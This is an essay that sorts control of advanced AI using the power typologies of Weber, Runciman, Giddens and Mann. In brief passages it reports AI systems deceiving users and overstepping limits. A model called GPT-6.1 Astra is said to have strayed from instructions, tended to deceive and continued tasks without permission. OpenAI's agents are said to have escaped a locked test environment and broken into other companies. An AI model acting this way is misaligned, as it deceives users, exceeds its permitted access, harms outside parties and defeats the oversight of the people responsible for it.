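# How Weber, Runciman, Giddens and Mann Would Classify Control of Advanced AI

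## What control of advanced AI is, and what a typology of power does

Control of advanced AI is the ability to decide what the most capable AI systems do, who may use them and on what terms. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have a large share of this control because they train the strongest models and run the services most other people use to reach them. Sociologists have argued for more than a century about what makes some people powerful, and they can now ask whether the people who control the strongest AI systems hold a kind of power that landowners, generals or priests held before them, or a new kind.

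A typology of power sorts power into a few kinds. Historians use one to compare cases that look nothing alike. If a twelfth-century bishop and a twentieth-century newspaper owner both got their way mainly by shaping what people believed, then anyone worried about the owner has reason to study what restrained the bishop.

Lawyers put such categories to more practical use. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out that American tax law treats Bitcoin as property, while American commodities regulators treat it as a commodity. They argue that lawmakers now do the same with AI, calling it a product in one statute and infrastructure or a platform in another, and that the choice of category determines when, if ever, the law recognizes a concentration of power. They concede that institutions normally learn by borrowing existing categories, and that this often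 works well. People who mistake a familiar power for a new one discard what earlier generations learned about restraining it. The opposite mistake may lead them to rely on restraints that do not work.

### Four schemes that sort different things

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German founder of sociology, distinguished classes, status groups and parties. W. G. Runciman (1934–2020), a British sociologist, held that people in different social roles compete for control of the means of production, persuasion and coercion. Anthony Giddens (born 1938), also British, divided resources into allocative ones, which give command over material things, and authoritative ones, which give command over other people's actions. Michael Mann (born 1942), the British-born author of a multi-volume history of power, traces power to ideological, economic, military and political sources. The works that set out these schemes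 do not discuss today's AI, so any classification of AI under a theorist's name is an inference from his scheme, not his own view.

The four lists contain different sorts of thing, so they are not simply rival answers to one question. Weber lists groups of people, namely classes, status groups and parties, which he calls "phenomena of the distribution of power within a community". Giddens lists resources, meaning whatever an actor draws on to get things done. Runciman lists means of making other people comply, which work through their livelihood, their beliefs or their fear of force. Mann's sources are organized networks of people. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume of essays on Mann, Schroeder describes networks as the "containers" of the four sources and stresses that for Mann power never exists apart from some organization.

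A newspaper shows how classifications of power depend on what is being sorted. Someone who sorts resources would separate the printing press from the editor's authority over the reporters. Someone who sorts means would put the whole enterprise under persuasion, perhaps noting that it also pays wages. Someone who sorts groups would look at the people around the newspaper: who owns it, who must sell their labour to it, and who gains standing by writing for it. Someone who sorts organizations would ask how far the network of correspondents and readers extends, and who can give orders within it. All four could be right. Two schemes can likewise classify AI differently without contradicting each other, so a reader has to check what each one sorts before counting how many agree.

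### What counts as power

The schemes need a common starting point, and Weber's definition of power is the usual one. *Class, Status, Party*, an essay published after Weber's death, defines power as the chance that one or more people have "to realize their own will" in action that involves others, even if some of those others resist. Because power in this sense is a likelihood, a company that could shut out a customer has power over that customer even if it never does so. Nor does anyone have to resist; it is enough that resistance would probably fail. Weber also warned against equating power with wealth. Economic power can result from power that people already hold on other grounds, and people seek power for its own sake as well as for the money or honour it may bring.

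Weber defines power as a relation between people, so by his definition a crane driver has no power over the crane, however well it responds to the controls. Weber did not consider AI, but his definition implies that control of an AI system becomes power only where it changes what other people can do or must put up with.

That leaves out something many people mean when they call AI powerful, which is that it lets humanity do more. Mann calls this collective power, a term he took from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Schroeder quotes Mann describing it as the power by which "persons in cooperation can enhance their joint power over third parties or over nature". Distributive power is the power some people hold over others, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

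One arrangement can involve both collective and distributive power. In October 2026 Google announced a programme that gives 10,000 scientists and researchers six months of free access to the best version of its Gemini models, as Okonji (2026) reports in *Google Opens Global Public Access to Gemini 4 Argon App*. If the models help the researchers do more than before, collective power increases. Google also has distributive power because it sets the number of places and the length of the free period, even if every researcher welcomes the offer.

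A large increase in collective power need not change distributive power very much. On Schroeder's reading, Mann holds that industry and capitalism in the nineteenth century raised collective power so much that they revolutionized the other sources of power, above all the reach of the state, but did not fundamentally transform distributive power. Marxists would dispute that. Because the two kinds of power are distinct, the novelty and enormous effects of a technology such as AI would not by themselves show that its owners hold a new kind of power over other people.

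### The parts of AI control and who holds them

A company that wants to control an advanced AI system needs computing hardware, the trained model, people who know how to build it, and some way of governing its use. Different parties control these resources, so nobody holds AI as a single possession.

The hardware costs the most. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent on a year earlier, and their plans for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. These sums cover capital projects of every kind, but most of the money goes to AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). With Oracle added, the five companies spent $556.9 billion from January to September, more than the $542.9 billion of cash their businesses generated,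 according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Very few organizations could match that. The companies that develop models do not always own the data centres. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, as IBTimes Australia notes, and Amazon rents computing power to AI developers, so some of the companies that control access to a model depend on other companies for computing power.

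Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer that publishes its weights cannot take the model back from people who have copied it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models.

Companies do not own their skilled employees, who can resign, refuse a task or talk to reporters, and some have recently talked. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people who know the internal debates at the two companies. According to them, both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and people inside are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are unnamed, and outsiders cannot measure how much more powerful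 the unreleased models are. If the account is right, the public products are a poor guide to what these companies control.

User access is the part of AI control that outsiders see. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it through consumer and business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which relays a company briefing of December 2. Google counts a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, but the Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, warns against comparing that figure directly with OpenAI's weekly one. Audience size is a poor guide to revenue. When Anthropic went public in November, it disclosed about 40 million customers, a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience, yet Mediasat gives its latest quarterly revenue as $17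 billion, against $10 billion a quarter for OpenAI. A typology that measures power by money would therefore rank the two companies in the opposite order from one that measures it by audience.

Developers also decide when access begins. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. According to Okonji, Google opened the model to users worldwide about two weeks later, in mid-October, after safety tests with government and cybersecurity teams. OpenAI went further in September and dropped the planned debut of GPT-6.1 Astra. TVN24 reports that the model strayed too often from its instructions, tended to deceive and sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission.

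The Astra case also bears on training, the part of AI control in which developers set, imperfectly, how a model behaves. OpenAI had full control over whether the public got Astra but incomplete control over what Astra did. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further and treat some AI systems as actors in society with power of their own, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They present this as a claim about how such systems function and leave aside whether a system has a mind. A model that disobeys its developer is only weak evidence for their view, because Weber's definition requires a will that prevails, and a machine can escape control without anyone's will prevailing through it. Whether or not AI systems hold power themselves, we still have to ask what kind of power their controllers hold.

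Finally, AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI sells personal agents called "dots". Each dot runs on a computer in the cloud, watches the user's email and calendar, and can sign in to websites with the user's permission. The user and OpenAI share control. The user grants the permissions and confirms every payment, while OpenAI sets the usage limits and decides which plans and regions get the service.

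### Five test cases and four verdicts

Five uses of this control differ enough from one another to put a typology under strain.

1. Rationing and pricing access: OpenAI offers dots on its $20-a-month plan and, as Mediasat notes, has not said whether people without a subscription will get them.
2. Cutting a customer off: suppose a developer closes the account of a software firm whose only product runs on the developer's model, and the product stops working the same afternoon.
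3. Shaping what a model tells its users: Google says it trained Gemini 4 Argon to drop robotic phrases, and a developer could use training in the same way to change how a model answers questions about a war or an election.
4. Using AI to watch and direct people: suppose a police force has an AI system follow people across camera footage and choose where officers go next.
5. Having AI agents do what once took a staff: Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software as of May 2026, by the company's figures in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

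The two hypothetical cases are plausible. Any company that sells access by account can close an account, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues already count policing and access to public benefits among the areas where AI systems increasingly come between the state and the citizen. The Anthropic figure shows less than it may seem to, because the company still employs engineers. With a much more productive tool, they produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A pure instance of the fifth case, in which a manager gives orders and no human has to carry them out, is still partly an extrapolation.

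There are four possible verdicts for each scheme. AI control may fit one existing category, as it would if every case came down to selling a scarce good on a market. It may be spread over several, so that pricing access belongs with commerce, shaping answers with preaching, and surveillance with police work. AI would then combine powers that different people used to hold, but none of those powers would be new in kind. AI control may need a new category, if the cases share something important that no existing category captures. Or it may not be the sort of thing the scheme classifies. A scheme that sorts groups of people has no place for a technology or for control of it, only for the groups whose position that control improves or worsens, so its lack of a category for AI is not a flaw.

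## Mann's four sources of social power

In *The sources of social power* (1986), the first of four volumes on the history of power, Mann distinguishes four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. He arrived at this scheme while teaching sociological theory at the University of Essex, where he noticed in his reading for the course that Marx and Weber both had three-part models. Weber distinguished class, status and party, and Marxists of the day found economic, ideological and political levels in Marx. Mann added military power as a result of an argument about the nuclear arms race. Many of his friends on the left blamed the race on the struggle between capitalism and communism, but he thought it looked more like the rivalries of earlier great powers, and he began to treat armed force as separate from the state.

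The book's opening chapter, *Societies as organized power networks*, cites Weber, Runciman and Giddens, and the latter two commented on drafts of the book. Mann accepts that he resembles Weber in many ways, but he expects more of his four sources than Weber did of class, status and party. In a preface added in 2012, Mann writes that Weber meant those three only as useful tools for particular contexts and would probably have found a list of four too limiting. Mann asks anyone who explains a large social change to consider all four sources, even if one or two prove to have had little effect. He also calls the scheme "more of a model than a hard theory", so proposing a fifth source would amend the model.

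### The needs and the organizations

In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann defines power as the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. His four sources are organizational means of pursuing any goal, rather than motives. Someone who wants to be rich may go into trade, join a conquering army or rise in a wealthy church, and Mann would classify their power by the organization they used.

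Ideological power starts from the human need to find ultimate meaning, share norms and values, and take part in ritual and art with others. Churches and political movements exercise it. Science cannot test whether a god exists or a socialist future would work, so people rely on belief, and whoever offers plausible beliefs can gain power over them. Mann distinguishes ideologies by how independent they are. A transcendent ideology, such as a new religion or fascism, draws converts from many existing organizations and builds one of its own. An immanent ideology strengthens the morale of a group that already exists. An institutionalized ideology, such as patriarchy in Mann's account, is so settled that people hardly notice it, and it has very little power apart from the institutions it supports.

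Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature produces. Industrial capitalism has organized it in modern times, with a few people owning most of the resources and most others selling their labour. Economic power changes societies slowly, but it enters daily life more routinely than the other three sources do.

Military power serves both defence and attack. In 1986 Mann defined it as physical force organized as "concentrated coercion". He later decided that "coercion" was too weak a word, because an employer who threatens to dismiss a worker also coerces, as does a bishop who cows his priests into silence. He revised the definition to "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence". Guerrillas and criminal gangs, as well as armies, can have military power.

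Mann defines political power as the routine regulation of social life from a centre across a territory, through laws, courts and ministries, and holds that only states have it. He knowingly departs here from Weber, who found parties in organizations of every kind. Some sociologists dispute Mann's separation of the state's power from its army's. The restriction to states matters for AI because a company may write rules for a billion users, and even set up a tribunal to hear their appeals, without having any political power in Mann's sense.

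### Overlapping networks

According to Schroeder, the best-known statement in Mann's sociology is that societies consist of "multiple overlapping and intersecting networks of social power". Mann thinks no society is the container most people picture, with an economy, a government and some churches inside a national border. A medieval villager might owe labour to a manor a mile across, live under a king whose law stopped at the coast, and belong to a Church that stretched from Ireland to Poland. None of these was the villager's "society", and a change in one could upset the others.

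Organizations also do not stay within one source of power. P2P Foundation's *Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann* quotes Mann's phrase for this, "the promiscuity of organizations and functions". In his example, medieval European states did almost nothing but politics, whereas states in modern capitalist societies are economic organizations too.

Mann describes the reach of a network with two pairs of terms. Extensive power organizes large numbers of people over a wide territory, in cooperation that need only be "minimally stable" (Mann 1986, quoted in *Interrogation week 8*, a seminar paper on Mann). Intensive power organizes people tightly and gets a high level of commitment from them. A world religion may have extensive power over all its nominal members but intensive power only over its monks.

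The other pair, authoritative and diffused power, concerns how people come to comply. Authoritative power works through commands that subordinates consciously obey. Diffused power spreads without a command, as when a fall in the price of wheat leads farmers on different continents to plant something else. Market constraints are so impersonal that they can feel natural, and Mann says people may almost stop seeing them as power. Armies and states rely more on command, while markets and ideologies rely more on diffusion. Economic organizations normally combine the two, since a factory, for example, has managers and also sells into a market.

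These networks never fit together perfectly, and Mann explains much social change by the gaps between them. New networks emerge "interstitially", in gaps within and between established institutions where nobody has full control. They rarely start from nothing; Luther, for example, developed his theology mainly in response to disputes inside the Catholic Church. On Mann's account, his doctrines changed the world only once they became linked to capitalism and to a shift in power between states.

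### Where technology belongs

Mann treats technology mainly as a cause of growth in collective power, or what people can do together, and not as one of the four sources. He argues that innovations that increase this power, such as literacy, coinage and fossil fuel, almost never disappear once people have adopted them. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century, when rising productivity in farming and industry allowed the world's population to increase from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010.

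An invention changes distributive power, the power some people hold over others, by altering what an army, a market, a state or a church can do. European navies put cannon on ships, and European armies later took handguns and artillery overseas, where they could defeat Asian forces many times their size. The victors used their advantage to impose monopolies of trade and land. Guns extended military power and then economic power, but the people who gained were those who already commanded fleets and companies. Mann counts hundreds of people who improved the steam engine over 150 years. In his scheme, any power James Watt gained over others through his engine would count as the economic power of a patent holder and manufacturer.

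Schroeder has objected for years that Mann's four sources leave out science and technology. He holds that market capitalism, the state, and science joined to technology are the three autonomous structures of modern societies. He argues that science cannot simply be classed as ideology, because it produces findings that others can replicate and refine, and does not depend on belief.

In his third volume, Mann agrees that science differs from every other form of knowledge and has enormously increased what human groups can do. But he finds that it has "very little distributive power". Scientists rarely try to command obedience, and their institutes have almost no capacity to mobilize a social movement, as Schroeder himself accepts. Mann's main example is nuclear power, where physicists made the discoveries but holders of economic, political and military power decided what to do with them. Still,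 he admits that science complicates his model.

The reply did not persuade Schroeder (2016), who still argues in *Mann's globalizations and their limits* that "technoscientific culture" is a separate source of power. In his introduction to the same volume, he counts three sources of power instead of Mann's four, and notes that another contributor, Risto Heiskala, also faults Mann for leaving out science and technology.

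Mann has the stronger argument about physicists, but his reasons do not easily apply to AI developers. OpenAI employs scientists, but it also sells a service and decides who gets it, which no physics institute could do with nuclear fission. However, this difference exists because OpenAI is a business, and Mann's list already covers businesses under economic power. Adding technoscience as a fifth source would not settle the matter either. A university group that publishes all its results and controls nobody would belong to it just as much as OpenAI does, so classifying an organization under technoscience would reveal little about who has power over whom.

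The nineteenth century is a doubtful precedent for AI in another respect. On Schroeder's reading of Mann, distributive power changed little then because capitalism worked through diffused power rather than command, and so did not reorganize relations between classes. That explanation fits AI poorly, because the strongest systems come from a few companies, each of which can change the terms for all its users with a single decision. AI may still leave distributive power much as it was, but Mann's account of steam and factories gives little reason to expect that.

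### The test cases in Mann's terms

Mann's history ends in 2011, so every verdict on AI here is an inference from his definitions.

Rationing and pricing access is economic power. When OpenAI charges for its personal agents, it acts like any seller of a scarce service, and a buyer who dislikes the price can look for another seller. If a government decided who could use the strongest models, for example by requiring a licence from a ministry, that would be political power, even if the company still charged for access.

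Cutting a customer off is also economic power, however much damage it does. Mann revised his definition of military power precisely to exclude pressure of this kind, such as an employer's threat of dismissal. A software firm that loses its only product in an afternoon may still feel that the developer has used force against it. The case is harder if the customer is an army in the middle of a campaign, because soldiers might die when the developer closes the account. Even then, the developer would have withdrawn a supply without organizing any violence, and historians would say the same of a manufacturer who stopped delivering shells. Cutting off differs from pricing mainly because a price is largely diffused power, while closing an account is a decision by identifiable people about a particular customer.

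Of Mann's four sources, a developer that shapes what its model tells users comes closest to having ideological power, though how close depends on the answers. *Sources of power*, a set of university teaching notes on the 1986 chapter, describes Mann's ideological power as the social organization of "knowledge and meaning", and by that wording almost anything a model tells people might count. Mann's later remarks on science suggest a narrower definition. An answer about the boiling point of water can be refuted and requires no commitment, while an answer about who is to blame for a war may carry norms with it. If a developer trains its model to repeat what most respectable people already think about the war, the result resembles an institutionalized ideology, which Mann thinks has only minimal independent ideological power. A transcendent ideology would have to claim to explain society as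 a whole, offer a better future to work for, and have followers prepared to make sacrifices, not just a large audience for a chatbot.

The case is also hard to classify under Mann's distinction between authoritative and diffused power, because it combines the two. Ideologies normally spread in a "decentered" way, with nobody in charge of the whole process. A developer, however, decides centrally how its model will treat a question and carries out that decision through ordinary commands to its staff. The effect then reaches users through the model's tone and emphasis, which none of them experiences as an order. Editors and official churches have done something similar, but a model can give each user a different answer, which an editor cannot do with an article.

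Using AI to watch and direct people could fall under three of the sources. A police force that follows people across camera footage exercises political power. An army that does the same in occupied territory, backed by the threat of death, exercises military power, and a warehouse that times its workers exercises economic power. Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power also applies to the police. Schroeder explains that a state has despotic power when it can impose its will on society from above, and infrastructural power when it can reach into everyday life and carry out its decisions on the ground. Absolute monarchs had much despotic power but little infrastructural power, today's democracies are the reverse, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both. AI surveillance would raise infrastructural power almost by definition. Whether it also made a state more despotic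 would depend on what the courts and voters could still stop.

When AI agents do work that once required a staff, the source of power they add to depends on who employs them. AI agents that process loans for a bank add to its economic power, and AI agents that assess taxes for a ministry add to the state's political power. At Anthropic, where engineers now produce far more code with Claude's help, the clearest change is in collective power. AI agents also pose a difficulty for Mann because he defines authoritative power by the conscious obedience of subordinates. A manager who replaces a hundred clerks with AI agents has fewer subordinates and, in that sense, less authoritative power, even though just as many orders get carried out. Historians who use Mann's terms have never had to separate obedience from the execution of orders to this extent.

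### The strict reading

On a strict reading of Mann, control of AI is spread over the four existing sources of power and is not a fifth. Ideological, economic and political power appear in the test cases directly or through a customer, while military power appears only when armed organizations use the systems. Domhoff (2012), an American sociologist who builds on Mann's model, also keeps to four sources. He traces the organizations that supply today's political elites to four main networks of power, and looks for their origins as far back as small bands of hunters and gatherers. If four networks have been enough to describe every society from hunting bands to nation-states, a new kind of software company is unlikely to require a fifth.

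A strict reader can accept that a single company might hold several kinds of power at once. The British East India Company traded, ran a private army, and came to tax and govern much of India. Mann cites its army as an example of armed force organized outside the state. Contemporaries had good reason to find this combination of powers alarming, but describing it doesn't require a special category of "company power". In 1858, the British state took over the Company's rule in India.

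This reading assumes that a historian can analyze each use of AI separately without losing anything important. That is reasonable when different organizations control the different uses, but weaker when one developer uses the same model to set prices for businesses, influence how voters hear about an election and supply software to the police. Each activity has its own category and may have its own regulator. A regulator who looked only at prices could miss how the company's influence over public opinion helped it keep competitors out. Mann would at least expect this kind of interaction, since he more often looks for explanations in combinations of sources than in one source alone.

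The strict reader also assumes that AI developers will continue to depend on people who hold the older kinds of power. They do at present. OpenAI relies on Oracle for data centres, and Google tested its strongest model with government teams before releasing it to the public. Neither company seems able to operate independently of markets and states.

### The permissive reading

Mann's writings could also support a different conclusion. AI developers grew up in a gap of the kind he describes, between university research, the software industry and the state, and for some years none of the three firmly controlled them. They recruited from universities, raised money from technology companies and later found customers in governments. A permissive reader of Mann could say that a new network is forming in that gap and might in time become as distinct as the other four.

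The state is the best precedent for a new source of social power. Mann argues that for more than 90 percent of their time on earth, human groups sought to prevent states from emerging. Where states did emerge, particular combinations of ideological, economic and military power created them. Once they existed, they had effects that could not be reduced to those three, above all the "caging" of social life within a territory. Political power thus began as a by-product of the other three and became a source in its own right. Mann does not conclude that this could happen again, but his account of the state gives no reason to rule it out.

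The comparable development would be for every other powerful organization to depend on AI developers for its thinking. If banks, ministries, armies and churches could no longer plan or administer anything without models from two or three companies, and no one else could build such models, those companies could set conditions for all the other networks at once. It would be misleading to call their power economic merely because they were paid, much as it would be to call a king's power economic because he collected taxes.

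The permissive reading requires several things to be true, and there is little evidence for them. Mann (2016), in *Response to the critics*, writes that each of his four sources generates its own networks, has its own logic of development, and cannot be reduced to the others. AI developers certainly have networks, but a logic of development that differs from the ordinary commercial one is much harder to find, since they compete for customers, capital and staff as other technology companies do. The permissive reading also requires them to keep control of the strongest systems for a long time, and each developer that publishes the weights of a nearly equivalent model weakens the others' position.

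It is also unclear what human need a fifth source would serve. One candidate is the need to have someone or something else solve one's problems. People have always met that need by hiring experts or consulting priests, whom Mann already covers under economic and ideological power.

A developer that kept its best model for internal use would strengthen the permissive case more than any rise in usage would. Employees say Anthropic and OpenAI are debating this option. Such a developer would give up the revenue that ties it to customers. If it used the model only to make better products, its power would still be economic, because Mann's definition covers production as well as trade. The economic label would start to look wrong if the developer could fund itself while refusing both buyers and governments, and used the model to get what it wanted from each of them. No AI developer is known to be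 in that position, and the strict reading fits the present companies better.

Permissive readers also have to distinguish new networks from new sources of power. Mann expects new networks to emerge all the time, but in his history they usually reorganize an existing source, as capitalism did with economic power and Christianity did with ideological power. AI developers could therefore become as important as the medieval Church without adding a fifth source to Mann's four.

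## Weber's class, status and party

Mann found one model for his four sources in Weber's class, status and party, but Weber used these terms for groupings of people rather than means of getting one's way. A class, in his sense, is a set of people whom the distribution of power has left in a similar position. AI, like oil, is something such groups can control, so it does not fit beside them as a fourth item. It makes more sense to ask which groups gain or lose when a few companies control the strongest AI systems, and whether any group forms that Weber's three terms cannot describe.

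Weber's definition of power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) allows the chance of prevailing to have any basis. Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, explains that Weber saw no end to the possible bases, which might include bribery, violence or a good argument. Weber therefore did not list them. He called power "sociologically amorphous" and went on to study rule, which he could sort into types. Anter regrets this and points to the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who later distinguished four forms of power. One of them, the "power of data constitution", belongs to people who make the things that others have to live with ("data" here are the facts that people find in place). A developer who decides how a model behaves would have a lot of this power, but Weber himself left no comparable list to which AI could add a new form.

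### Class and the market

Weber defines a class by what its members can expect from a market. People share a class situation if their chances of getting goods, decent living conditions and satisfying experiences have a common cause, and that cause is what they own or can do for pay. The basic division is between property owners, who can hold out for a better price, and people with only their labour to offer, who must sell it to live. Weber then divides the owners by what they own, such as land, mines, ships, money or "transferable monopolies of any kind", and the rest by the services they offer.

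In a later chapter, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber separates property classes, whose position depends mainly on what they own, from acquisition classes, whose position depends on how well they can exploit services on the market. Entrepreneurs are his typical privileged acquisition class. (Readers who look up the English texts will find "class situation" in the translation by Gerth and Mills and "class status" in the later chapter. The second phrase has nothing to do with status groups.)

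Owners of AI firms can belong to either a property class or a commercial class. An investor who holds shares in Anthropic and waits for them to rise belongs to a property class, while a founder who runs the company belongs to a commercial class as an entrepreneur. Model weights are an unusual kind of property because they lose most of their commercial value if they leak. They fit best among Weber's transferable monopolies.

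Weber allows that workers with special skills "commanding a monopolistic position" may belong to a privileged acquisition class, alongside bankers and shipowners. AI researchers fit here, although they do not own the weights. A researcher who knows how to train a frontier model can bargain with several rich employers, and one who also holds shares belongs partly to the property class. This bargaining power lasts only as long as the skill is scarce. Weber mentions weavers who were said to need five years to reach their highest productivity, an advantage that a machine able to weave as well on its first day would have ended. Anthropic's engineers already have Claude write most of their code. If AI systems also took over the research, the researchers would lose their bargaining power and keep only their savings and shares.

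Firms that depend on another company's model are in a weaker position than their balance sheets suggest. Weber classifies people, so his categories apply to the firms' owners. Someone who runs a software company on another company's model is an entrepreneur with customers and employees, but must keep renewing access to the model, which the business cannot make for itself. Weber describes a similar dependence in the putting-out system, in which merchants supplied craftsmen who worked at home. The two sides fought over access to the market and the price of the product. He also notes that the propertyless in antiquity and the Middle Ages protested against monopolies and against traders who withheld goods to raise the price. An owner's complaint that a developer has kept its best model off the market resembles those older disputes more than a modern dispute over wages.

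Workers whom employers replace with AI still have no property to live on, and their services now sell for less. Those who find other work have moved from one acquisition class to another, usually a worse one. Weber's labour market classes stop applying only if nobody will pay for anything a person can do. The nearest category would then be one of his underprivileged property classes, which include debtors, the poor and the outcasts of ancient cities. According to Weber, class struggles in antiquity were first about debt and then about the price of bread, while wages were a minor matter. People who could find no paid work because of AI might likewise fight over credit and the price of necessities, though this extrapolates from Weber to an extreme case.

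Weber insists that people in the same class situation often do not act together. They act as a class only when they can see that their position results from the distribution of property or the structure of the economy, and is not simply the way things are. Even then, they tend to turn on the opponent they deal with directly. Workers resent the manufacturer far more than the shareholder or the banker, although more of the profit goes to those two. A translator who loses her contracts because an agency has switched to AI will probably blame the agency. The model's developer, like the banker, takes its share without negotiating with her. Weber adds in the later chapter that workers organize most easily where many of them work in one place, an advantage that translators who work at home lack.

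Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy extended Weber's idea of class situation to software in *Classification situations* (2013), with credit scoring in the United States as their main case. Lenders had once mostly accepted or refused applicants, but scores let them lend to far more people on different terms and charge the lowest scorers the most. Fourcade and Healy call a person's place in such a ranking a classification situation and argue that it shapes life chances much as class situation did for Weber. Advanced AI could use far more of a person's record than a credit score does, and so rank people more finely. The credit case still fits Weber's own account of class, however, because the score hurts people through the price of a loan, and he already counted debtors and creditors as classes wherever a credit market existed.

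In *The Society of Algorithms* (2021), Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade describe a "coding elite" with technical control over the digital means of production, and a poorly paid or unpaid "cybertariat" whose work it exploits. They count programmers, executives, investors and computer science professors in the elite and observe that people move easily between these roles. Weber defines a social class as a cluster of class situations that people can easily move between during a career or across generations, so the coding elite is plausibly a social class in his sense. The term is less useful for locating control of AI because it covers both executives and engineers. OpenAI's executives can decide who gets the model, but an engineer there cannot do so alone, even if she is rich and hard to replace.

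### Status and technical change

For Weber, status rests on honour. Members of a status group expect a particular style of life from one another, and they keep outsiders at a distance, in the strictest cases by marrying only among themselves. They usually also reserve some material advantages, such as certain offices or trades. Money helps in the long run, but it isn't enough to gain admission. Weber says established groups never fully accept the newly rich, only those of their descendants who have had the right education and have never damaged their honour by working in business.

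Weber counts occupational groups as status groups, so AI researchers might be one. To decide, an observer would have to look beyond their pay and find out whether they recognize one another by a shared way of life, whether they choose friends and spouses from the same circle, and whether people without the usual background are excluded even when they can do the work. A laboratory that hires only from four universities, when better candidates apply from elsewhere, is practising closure rather than acting like a buyer in a market, who would hire anyone able to train a better model.

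Older professions such as law and medicine have more to lose, because they rely on formal education and occupational prestige, which Weber's later chapter names among the bases of status. If clients can get a competent legal opinion from a model for a few dollars, lawyers may lose some of the deference that went with their knowledge, even if they keep their legal monopoly on appearing in court. Weber writes, "Every technological repercussion and economic transformation threatens stratification by status", and adds that such changes bring class situation to the fore, meaning that what people can sell counts for more than the respect they used to command.

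Conversely, Weber expected status groups to grow and honour to regain its importance when economic positions stop shifting. Conventional privilege then turns easily into legal privilege. This suggests that the present competition over AI is a poor guide to what would follow it. If the same few companies stayed ahead for a generation, the families who owned them might acquire the honour that newly rich families lack, and the law might begin to reserve for them what they had first won by competition. Nobody can observe this yet, but it is one of the few places where Weber's scheme leads to a forecast about AI rather than a classification.

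Some access to AI already depends more on standing than on price. Google, for example, offers free places to 10,000 scientists and researchers, and a shopkeeper would not qualify even by offering to pay. Weber holds that status groups hamper markets by withholding goods from free exchange, but here Google, not the scientists, decided who should have the good. The scientists would have a status monopoly in his sense if they secured a rule reserving the strongest models for people with doctorates and then defended it against everyone else.

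### Parties, lobbying and the employees' letter

Weber says that parties "live in a house of 'power'". A party, in his sense, is any association that follows a plan to influence what a community does. The term covers factions in a chess club as well as electoral parties. A party usually pursues both a cause and jobs and honour for its leaders, though it may pursue only one of these. It may use violence, money, persuasion or what Weber calls "clumsy hoax". A party can exist only where a community has some rational order and a staff to enforce it, because a party tries to influence that staff and, if it can, fill it with its own followers.

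Companies that lobby are parties in this sense, even if they never run a candidate. Lobbying by AI companies would not have surprised Weber, who writes in the later chapter that privileged acquisition classes tend to secure their position by influencing the economic policy of governments. Election spending influences the same staff by helping to choose who directs it. Leading the Future, a political fund-raising group that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

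The companies do not form a single party. In July 2026 almost every major technology company signed an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later Anthropic published its own position. It denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of someone else's model. A company that sells access to secret weights has an obvious class interest in such a crackdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also spoke of authoritarian governments and of cyber and biological attacks, and Weber would see no need to choose between the class interest and this cause.

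Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from AI company employees on July 28. It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter started with 1,134 signatories, all from companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison gives a later count of 1,324. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

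The signatories fit Weber's definition of a party quite well. They had a stated goal and addressed a government with a staff able to act on it. They had little organization, but Weber allows for short-lived parties. The letter cut across class situation rather than setting workers against their employers, since owners, executives and salaried researchers took the same side of a public question. Amodei signed it, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company.

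Critics suspected a different motive. They said that people who call for AI regulation want "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the leading companies from competitors, or want to advertise how powerful their products are. O'Callahan, who signed the letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he agrees with it and that every signatory he knows is sincere. His testimony is good evidence of his friends' motives, but it does not answer the whole charge, because on Weber's account people can sincerely pursue a cause through a party that also serves their interests. Critics would do better to ask which companies could afford to comply with the rules that come out of the letter.

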